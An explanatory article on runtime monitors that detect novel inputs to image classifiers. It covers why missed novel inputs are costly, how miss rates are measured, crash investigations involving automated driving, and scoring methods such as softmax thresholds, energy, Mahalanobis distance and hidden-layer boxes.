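# Missed novel inputs in runtime monitors of AI classifiers: their cost, their measurement and how to reduce them

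## What is a runtime monitor, and what is a novel input?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers collect labelled examples and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing classification rules by hand. A runtime monitor is a second component that runs alongside the trained classifier and accepts or rejects its output for each input. Engineers want monitors in cars, drones and aircraft landing aids because testing before release cannot cover everything a camera will record.

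A novel input is one whose true class is missing from the classifier's list. For example, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of sign photographs that researchers have used since 2011, has 43 classes. New traffic rules that took effect in Germany on 28 April 2020 introduced a new sign (Polizei Bochum, *More protection for cyclists*). Sign 277.1 prohibits cars and other multi-track vehicles from overtaking two-wheelers, including bicycles (newsletter of the motorcycle-safety institute ifz, 2020). A classifier trained on the 2011 photographs has no class for this sign.

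### Why the classifier names a class anyway

An ordinary classifier cannot abstain: whatever the picture shows, the answer is always a class from the training list, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling point out in *Outside the Box* (2019). The reason is plain arithmetic. For each picture the network computes one number per class, z₁ to z₄₃ in the traffic-sign case. A function called softmax then turns these into positive shares that add up to one:

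pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₄₃))

The program reports the class with the largest share, which can never fall below 1/43 because there are 43 classes. It has no output for "none of these", so it picks one of the 43 signs whatever the picture shows. The shares only compare the 43 classes with one another, even though they look like probabilities, so a large share for "stop" is no evidence that the picture shows any of the 43 signs.

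The classifier might well label sign 277.1 as the general overtaking ban, which is in the collection and looks similar, and that confusion would do little harm. But nothing in the training makes the classifier choose the most sensible class for a novel input. *A novel network training approach for open set image recognition* (2021) gives the more worrying example of a classifier for ten street signs that mistakes a commercial billboard for a stop sign.

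Developers often assume that the data in training, in testing and in use all come from one distribution, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the closed-world assumption. This assumption fails, for example, when a dog crosses the road in front of a model whose training set, a well-known collection of city driving scenes, has no class for dogs (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*).

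### The monitor and the fallback

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they read the network's input (the pixels), its hidden layers (the intermediate numbers it computes between picture and answer) or its output (for instance, the softmax shares). The monitors in the survey leave the network untouched, so a team can add one to an existing classifier without retraining it or reopening its certification. Ferreira and colleagues also count as monitors networks that learn to classify and to reject in a single training run, but they object that changing such a monitor means retraining the whole model.

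In the design of Henzinger and colleagues, the classifier and monitor process the same picture in parallel, and together they output either a class or the warning "do not know". The warning makes the system safer only if it triggers a further action, called the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues list the usual fallbacks: switching to a simpler controller that does not depend on the network, handing over to a human driver, braking, or consulting a backup sensor. But a handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash, and for many vision tasks nobody has a simple controller that works without machine learning. Most research on monitors does not cover what happens after the warning.

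Novel inputs further limit how the system can respond. If the problem is a noisy camera, software can clean up the picture, or a second camera can supply a better one, and the classifier can try again. A sharper photograph of sign 277.1 wouldn't help, because the sign would still be novel to the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise that the response to a novel input should not depend on getting a better answer from the classifier, so the system has to respond without knowing what the object is.

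Most monitors compute a novelty score, a number that expresses how unfamiliar an input looks, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax share. Henzinger and colleagues tried this rule with two settings, one that rejected answers with a top share below 0.9 and one that rejected those below 0.99. A picture with a top share of 0.95 has a novelty score of 0.05, so it passes under the first setting and sets off an alarm under the second. A stricter threshold catches more novel inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones, whatever the score measures. Better scores, many of which use the hidden layers, reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

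### What a monitor can watch for

"Unfamiliar" covers several situations, and different research communities have built monitors for each, with little contact between them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitors into three groups by the danger they address. Its test case is a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands.

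**Departure from the operational design domain.** The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The runway network's ODD has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, that runway is fully visible, and it is clear daylight, with no fog or rain. To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, within 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. An ODD monitor mostly checks explicit rules like these, often with the help of other sensors such as satellite positioning, which locates the aircraft whatever the camera shows. An aircraft 6 degrees off to the side is outside the ODD even if the runway is sharp in the picture and the network finds it. The European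 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, separates the operating conditions of the whole system from a more detailed ODD for the machine-learning part, and expects the latter to guide both the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in operation.

**Out-of-distribution inputs.** An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Dario and colleagues use the term only for inputs inside the ODD, which the system should handle but the training data did not cover. These inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or content. A change in appearance, called covariate shift, leaves the true class among the known ones, as when an image of a runway is blurred or noisy. Changes in content include novel classes. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor computes each image's brightness,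 saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and raises an alarm when any of these is extreme compared with the training images. This is a reasonable check for covariate shift but would be a poor one for novel classes, since a new traffic sign on an ordinary afternoon has ordinary brightness and edges. They accept that changes in content call for methods that can interpret the scene.

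**Inputs outside the model scope.** The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular network is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the network's answer to the input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept exactly this set and reject the rest. The scope belongs to the network and not to the task: train a second network on the same pictures and it will make somewhat different mistakes, so its scope is different too. Nobody can check membership directly while the system is running, because that would take the true answer, and anyone who had the true answer would not need the classifier. What a monitor can do is look for signs of error in the hidden layers or the output.

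Four signs in front of a car built for German roads illustrate the differences between the groups. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD; Hodge and colleagues give a similar example of a Chinese sign and a car for the European market. Sign 277.1 is inside the ODD, on any natural reading of "German roads", but outside the training distribution. A familiar speed limit sign seen through sensor noise is a covariate shift, and the classifier may or may not read it correctly. A clean, familiar sign that the classifier misreads is inside both the ODD and the training distribution, but outside the model scope. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure inside the ODD. A rare sign may appear in too few training images, or the settings chosen for training may leave a gap in what the network learned.

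Guérin and colleagues show the practical consequences of the mismatch between OOD and model scope by brightening photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Their network classifies 93.7% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. If images at factor 2 count as out of distribution, a perfect OOD monitor rejects all of them, discarding about four correct answers for every wrong one. The same monitor accepts all the original images, including the roughly 6% that the network gets wrong.

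Novel classes escape this difficulty. When someone shows a frog to a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier, as Guérin and colleagues put it, "cannot be correct". Every novel input is therefore outside the model scope of every classifier with that list of classes, and accepting one is an error on either definition. (There is some blur even here. A photograph can be so badly damaged that people disagree about whether it still shows a dog.)

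The three groups are useful, but the borders between them are partly a matter of convention. The runway ODD excludes fog, for example, so the ODD monitor ought to catch a foggy approach. But the image collection came without weather records, and the ODD monitor of Dario and colleagues could check only the approach cone, so the other two monitors had to handle the artificially fogged images. The collection's makers had assembled it for landing, yet only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images lay inside the cone.

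Guérin and colleagues also classify monitors by what each monitor reads. They count any monitor that uses hidden layers or outputs as a model-scope monitor, because a strange pattern in the hidden layers may come from a strange picture or from the network mishandling a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. By that rule, the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues is a model-scope monitor because it reads hidden layers, even though it is designed to find novel classes. So are most methods published as "OOD detection". Guérin and colleagues use the terms "OOD" and "model-scope" for two ways of scoring the same monitor's answers, not for different methods.

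Definitions differ in other papers too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as outside the model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage relies on. An input that the network classifies correctly by luck would be outside the scope under this definition but inside it under Guérin's. Dario and colleagues include novel classes in "semantic shift", while Ferreira and colleagues use the term only for known classes with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an overturned truck.

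### Four outcomes

A monitor gives one of two verdicts, and the classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Sign 277.1 can produce only two of them, because the other two require a sign that the classifier reads correctly.

| | The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign 277.1**, which the classifier never learned, so that any class it names is wrong | **Correct alarm** (true positive): the system discards the wrong answer and the fallback takes over | **Miss** (false negative): the wrong answer goes on to the car as valid |
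| **A stop sign**, which the classifier names correctly | **False alarm** (false positive): the system loses a right answer and the fallback takes over without need | **Correct acceptance** (true negative): the car uses the right answer |

Here, "positive" means that the monitor raises an alarm, as it does in Henzinger and colleagues and in Ferreira and colleagues. Some papers instead call an accepted, familiar input the positive, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". The miss rate is the share of inputs the monitor should reject but accepts. If a monitor should reject all 100 photographs of sign 277.1 and rejects 70, its recall is 70% and its miss rate is 30%.

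The table leaves out the case of a familiar sign that the classifier misreads. If the monitor accepts the sign, people who judge monitors by model scope count a miss, while those who judge by distribution count a correct acceptance because the sign is of a known kind. The same monitor can therefore have two different miss rates on the same set of pictures.

"False negative" has another common meaning in computer vision. An object detector, unlike a classifier, has to find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each, and its false negatives are the objects it fails to find. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built a monitor for this failure: a second network that uses the internal features of a traffic-sign detector to raise an alarm when the detector has missed a sign. On German road images, with the monitor set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about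 91% of its alarms were correct. Each correct alarm identifies a false negative of the detector. The monitor's own false negatives are the other 20% of missed signs, for which it raised no alarm.

In the runway study, Dario and colleagues treat the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box where there is no runway. A box around empty grass is therefore a false positive of the detector, but if the monitor accepts that image, it also counts as a false negative of the monitor.

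## Why is a missed novel input usually worse than a false alarm?

Because a classifier has no right answer to give for a novel input, every miss lets a wrong answer through. That answer has the same form as a correct one, so the software that receives it acts on it. The fallback might have limited the damage, but it starts only after an alarm.

A false alarm wastes time or money, or requires a person to check an input the classifier had already classified correctly. As long as the fallback is safe, nobody gets hurt.

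Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, express the usual view as a safety score for each input x:

safety(x) = 0 if f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0, and 1 otherwise

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, y is the true class, and m(x) is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it accepts. Only an accepted wrong answer gets a safety score of zero. A false alarm gets the full safety score and counts separately as a loss of availability, the system's ability to do its job. The classifier is always wrong on a novel input (f(x) ≠ y), so the safety score then depends only on the monitor.

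The same preference appears in neighbouring fields. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict whether a machine in a given state could later reach an unsafe one. They consider that in safety-critical uses, a low rate of false negatives (dangerous states that the network classifies as safe) typically matters more than a low rate of false positives.

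But the formula assumes that every accepted error is equally dangerous and that every alarm leads to a safe outcome. Guerin and colleagues complain that researchers rarely state such assumptions. How well these assumptions hold depends on the application.

### A brain scan and a dog on the road

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses the example of a classifier trained on brain scans of healthy people and of people with Alzheimer's disease. The classifier can only answer "normal" or "Alzheimer's", so if the monitor accepts a scan from a patient with a brain tumour, the doctor receives a wrong answer. "Normal" could delay treatment, and "Alzheimer's" could lead to the wrong treatment. If the monitor rejects a healthy person's scan, a specialist looks at it and finds nothing wrong. This takes some working time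 and perhaps means an anxious wait for the patient.

Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that an uncertain system should pass the scan to an expert, and they aim to keep the miss rate below a fixed limit such as 5%. (They use the opposite convention and call misses "false positives".) The hospital could eliminate misses by sending every scan to the expert, but then the classifier would be useless.

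Their design also shows that misses are harder to discover than false alarms. The expert examines every scan the monitor rejects, and so finds and corrects each false alarm. Nobody would normally examine the accepted scans, so the system has to send a small random share of them to the expert to estimate the miss rate. A hospital without such spot checks could have a full record of its false alarms and no record of its misses, which would make the monitor look overcautious even if it missed many novel scans.

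Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that stops the car for a pedestrian but only slows it slightly for a moving vehicle. Suppose a dog walks into the road and the classifier, which has no class for dogs, labels it "vehicle". If the monitor accepts this label, the car slows only slightly and may hit the dog. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car can brake without identifying the animal.

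In the same car, a false alarm might concern a real van that the classifier has recognised correctly, making the car brake harder than necessary. On an empty street this delays the passengers by a few seconds, but a lorry close behind may hit the car. Ferreira and colleagues also consider the cautious extreme, a car that stops for every object its laser sensor detects, but they reject it because it would reduce the car's availability too much.

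### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and one called "other" for unknown objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence of events.

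| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
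| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her class changed, the software treated her as a new object and did not use the positions it had already recorded, so it could not infer that she was crossing. It predicted no goal for objects in the class "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

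At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. The system was designed to hold back the brakes for one second in such an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system then began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

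The crash is an imperfect example of a missed novel input. Pedestrians were among the known classes, and the software did label the woman an unknown object several times, which is roughly what a novelty monitor is for, but this label led to no cautious action. The crash is better evidence for two other parts of the argument, that a wrong class can cause errors in every later step and that recognising something as unknown helps only if a suitable fallback follows.

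According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Investigators also identified several things that could have changed the outcome, but a novelty monitor was not among them. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

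Uber later removed the one-second delay in stages and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This suggests that the company had given up some safety to avoid false alarms that were less of a problem than it feared. The evidence is limited because it comes from Uber, which had also changed other parts of the software.

### A monitor already on the road

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone. It includes a "degradation detection system" that should recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that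 impaired the cameras' view, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

These are covariate shifts, since glare does not turn the car ahead into a new class of object, but the consequences closely match the argument. The monitor raised no alarm, FSD kept driving, and the driver had no warning to act on. In some of the crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A test that only counts whether the monitor raised an alarm would score the late alerts as correct, even though an alert that leaves no time to react helps the driver little more than a miss.

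Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had carried it, but NHTSA did not say that it would have prevented them. In March 2026 the agency moved the case, which covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, to a further stage, engineering analysis, so its concerns are not yet a final finding. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

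### When a miss does no harm

A wrong answer matters only if it changes what the system does. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp but drives the same way, because it should avoid both. Guerin and colleagues point out that failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is less hazardous than other errors. Ferreira and colleagues also cite experiments by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

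So some missed novel inputs are harmless, and probably many are, like sign 277.1 when the classifier takes it for the general overtaking ban. For known classes, engineers have methods for working out in advance which confusions are dangerous. This is much harder for novel inputs, because they would have to list objects that nobody thought of when choosing the classes, and then guess which class the network would assign to each. Without such a list, it seems reasonable to treat a miss as dangerous wherever different classes lead to different actions.

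### When the fallback is dangerous

The other assumption, that the response to an alarm is safe, is weakest on fast roads. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit vehicles standing in traffic lanes. Both happened at night, at more than 70 mph, on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Three people died, all of them drivers of the stationary vehicles. One vehicle had broken down, another had stopped behind it to help, and investigators could not establish why the third was there. No monitor had stopped them, but an emergency stop in lane would leave a car in the same position. If the classifier was right and the alarm was false, the stop would create the only danger.

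The same crashes show how unreliable a human fallback can be. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled the conditions. In San Antonio, a camera-based driver monitor warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact that he was looking away, but he looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver monitor recorded the driver as attentive, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds. The NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired her and that she was also distracted, probably by her phone. Ford's monitor, which is meant to keep the driver ready to take over, missed this distraction because it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object held in front of it.

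Even a driver who is willing to take over needs time to respond. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds before a collision, just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often than those who had glanced away more briefly. At 75 mph, a car covers about 67 metres in two seconds. These drivers were steering the car themselves, so someone who has handed over the driving may well be slower. The NTSB also noted in its Tempe investigation that people watch an automated system less carefully as its failures become rarer. A good classifier therefore tends to make people a less reliable fallback, although frequent false alarms can also teach them to ignore warnings.

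Similarly, in the medical case, sending a scan to a specialist is a safe fallback only if a specialist is available and the patient can wait. If the classifier has correctly found something urgent and nobody can review the scan until morning, a false alarm could do as much harm as a miss. Guerin and colleagues designed their more general measures so that a wrong rejection can lower the safety score, which the simple formula does not allow.

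The case for treating a miss as the worse error is therefore strongest when a wrong class would change the system's action and a safe alternative is available in time, as with a routine brain scan. The case is much weaker for a car in fast traffic with no safe place to stop. It also rests on comparing one miss with one false alarm. If novel inputs are rare, a monitor may raise hundreds of false alarms for every miss, and their combined harm can be large even when each one does little.

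## How do monitors recognise novelty, and why do they miss?

A monitor cannot check the classifier's answer against the true class, so it has to measure something else that usually differs between known and novel inputs. It misses novel inputs whose measurements resemble those of known inputs.

Most monitors take this measurement from the last two steps of the network. By the last hidden layer, the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers called features, between a few dozen and a few thousand of them. The output layer then computes one number per class, called a logit (the z in the softmax formula), as a weighted sum of the features:

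z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the list of features, w_c holds the weights for class c, and b_c is a fixed offset. Softmax then turns the logits into shares. A monitor can read the features, the logits or the shares, but each step from features to shares loses some information.

To compare monitors, researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of known test inputs, then measure the share of inputs from other image collections that it accepts. Many papers call this miss rate a false positive rate because they treat acceptance as the positive result. A monitor that guessed at random would miss 95% of those inputs at this setting.

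### The largest softmax share

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest rule on images, text and speech. It flags an input when the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Its main weakness is that classifiers can give novel inputs high probabilities. In their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, a logit lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

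The rule works at all because novel inputs tend to get somewhat lower top shares than known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave photographs of scenes to a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the average top share was 72%. In a random pair of one known and one novel picture, the known one had the higher top share about 95% of the time. (Researchers call this probability the AUROC; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.) But when a digit classifier was given printed characters, the average top share was 92% and the AUROC was only 85%.

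Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and plotted its softmax outputs for 1,000 pictures of each known class and 1,000 of a class it had never seen. The three outputs add up to one, so each picture is a point on a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one class. The known pictures gathered at the corners or along the edges, where one output is zero. The unknown pictures gathered in much the same places, so Henzinger and colleagues needed thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.99, and even these miss a novel picture right in a corner.

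*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a mathematical reason to expect high top shares on such inputs. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If one multiplies every value of an input by an ever larger number t, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the gaps between the logits grow with t, so the top share approaches 100%. With two logits of 2t and t, for example, the top share is 73% at t = 1 and 99.3% at t = 5.

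Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. A threshold on the share cannot catch such inputs. The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits t. It makes overconfidence on novel pictures less surprising but doesn't prove that any particular picture will get a high share.

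### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 12, 4 and 3 give exactly the same shares as logits of 6, −2 and −3, with a top share of 99.95% in both cases, even though the network responded much more strongly to the first picture. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this overall level:

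E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

where K is the number of classes. The two pictures have energies of about −12 and −6, and the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is too high. The idea is that training raises the logit of the correct class for every training picture, which pushes the energy of familiar pictures down.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two real pictures. The top softmax share was 1.0 for a photograph from CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which was novel to the network. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which a threshold can easily separate. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the average miss rate at the 95% setting fell from 51% with the softmax share to 33% with energy. The gain varied widely between collections. The miss rate fell from 31% to 8% for one collection of cropped scenes, but only from 59% to 53% for close-ups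 of textures.

The energy score misses novel inputs that produce a large logit for any known class. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits than others, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. A novel input that the network assigns to one of these classes can therefore look more familiar than it should. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, which removes this offset but not the other causes of large logits.

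### Distance in feature space

Other monitors skip the logits and ask how far the features lie from those of the training pictures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature list μ_c of each class, along with a matrix Σ that describes how features spread around these averages. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

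d(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

With Σ⁻¹, the score measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another by about 0.1, independently of each other. A picture off by 1 in only the first feature has a score of about 1, while one off by 1 in only the second has a score of about 100.

The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread for every class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real features and found that it failed for every class. Their monitor, which doesn't rely on it, scales every feature list to length one, measures the distance from the new picture to each training picture, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest as the novelty score.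 For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, they set k to 50.

The nearest-neighbour rule adds computation because the monitor has to search the stored training features for every input. Sun and colleagues say that modern search software takes milliseconds even for billions of images, but Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count the search as a significant overhead.

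Sun and colleagues ran all four scores on the same CIFAR-10 network. These are the miss rates with 95% of known pictures accepted:

| Novelty score | House numbers | Textures | Places | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 60% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| Energy | 54% | 55% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28% | 27% | 48% | 29% |

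Energy and Mahalanobis distance have the same average miss rate but very different weaknesses. The Mahalanobis monitor catches nearly all the house numbers but misses most of the places, and nobody could have predicted this from the known pictures alone. The nearest-neighbour monitor is the best on average, but it would be the wrong choice for someone who expected house numbers. A miss rate therefore depends on the kind of novelty as well as the monitor, and a rate measured on one kind may be a poor guide to another.

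### Stored on-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each ReLU neuron in a layer is on (its value is above zero) or off. After training, the network processes the training pictures again, and the monitor stores, for each class, the on-off pattern of every picture that the network classifies correctly. In operation, the monitor compares each new picture's pattern with those stored for the class that the network has predicted.

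The monitor compares patterns by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. It raises an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than γ positions. For example, with three neurons and 001 as the only stored pattern, the monitor accepts only 001 when γ = 0, and also accepts 101, 011 and 000 when γ = 1.

Such a monitor cannot distinguish a barely active neuron from a very active one, so it accepts any novel input that activates the usual neurons, even at unusual strengths. Raising γ also widens the accepted region quickly. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern adds 40 others at distance one and another 780 at distance two.

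The first results show this cost, although they concern known pictures that the network misclassified and not novel classes. Cheng and colleagues used a network for handwritten digits that got 1.19% of its test pictures wrong. From the alarm rates they report, one can work out how many of these errors the monitor caught:

| γ | Pictures that set off an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
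|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | about 69% | about 31% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | about 37% | about 63% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | about 16% | about 84% |

Cheng and colleagues report that, with γ = 2, their monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and almost a third of its alarms are correct. Both figures are accurate, but it also misses about five out of six errors.

They also built a monitor for the stop-sign class of the German traffic-sign collection, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in a layer. At γ = 0 it raised an alarm for 33% of the pictures, which is far too many for a network with an error rate of about 3%. At γ = 3 it raised an alarm for 4.6%, and the network had misclassified just over half of those pictures.

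### Boxes around hidden-layer values

Henzinger and colleagues store the range of each neuron's values and not just whether it is on. They build their monitor in three steps, which they repeat for every class:

1. Run the trained network on the training pictures of the class and record the values in the chosen hidden layer. Leave out the pictures that the network misclassifies (their experiments suggested that this reduces misses).
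2. Group the recorded values into clusters, adding clusters until another one barely improves the fit.
3. For each cluster, note the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.

In operation, the network predicts a class and the monitor reads the same hidden layer. If the layer's values lie inside one of the boxes for that class, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

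Their small example has a layer of two neurons and one cluster per class. Four training inputs of class A produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for the other class, B, runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

Suppose a novel input lands at (0.35, 0.47), which is inside A's box but outside B's. If the network predicts class A, the monitor accepts the input, which is a miss. If the network predicts class B, the monitor raises an alarm. A novel input at (0.20, 0.40) lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it whichever class the network predicts.

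The example also shows how a region can be too coarse. The point (0.30, 0.51) combines the lowest first value of class A with the highest second value. No training input produced this combination, but the monitor accepts it because it checks each neuron separately. With more neurons, much more of the box contains no training inputs. A box over 40 neurons has about a trillion corners, while the digit collection has 60,000 training pictures. Clustering helps by replacing one large box with several smaller ones, and designers can also resize the boxes or watch more layers.

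Boxes can guarantee that alarms are correct, but not that acceptances are. The monitor never rejects a training input that was used to build its boxes. If the boxes have grown to contain everything the known classes can produce, every rejected input does not belong to the class that the network named. Henzinger and colleagues note that the reverse does not hold, because a point inside a box may still belong to another class. They suggest running a different kind of novelty detector in parallel for such cases, but when they combined their boxes with a softmax threshold, they found no combination that worked better.

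The threshold rule is a special case of their method, with one box per class on the output layer. Each box runs from the threshold to 1 for its own class's share and leaves the other shares unrestricted.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by treating classes left out of training as novel. They trained the network on the first k of n classes, built the boxes from the same pictures, and ran both on test pictures of all n classes. They repeated this for different values of k on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and on German traffic signs, which have 43. The softmax thresholds performed poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, even after an adjustment for the number of classes. The researchers judged the boxes effective at detecting novel pictures, and checking one picture took less than a millisecond on a laptop.

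In one variant, the monitor also learned from the test pictures of the known classes. This eliminated the false alarms but often barely changed the number of novel pictures it caught. More data from the known classes can therefore remove false alarms without reducing misses. This makes sense if the missed pictures lie in the middle of the boxes rather than in a gap that better data would reveal.

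The traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training pictures, too few for the boxes to stabilise. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%. They reported results for up to 20 known classes. Their counts mix novel signs with known signs that the network misread, so they don't isolate the miss rate for novel signs. These experiments from 2018 and 2019 used small networks and small pictures, so they are best read as demonstrations that the idea works.

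### Why a novel object can look familiar

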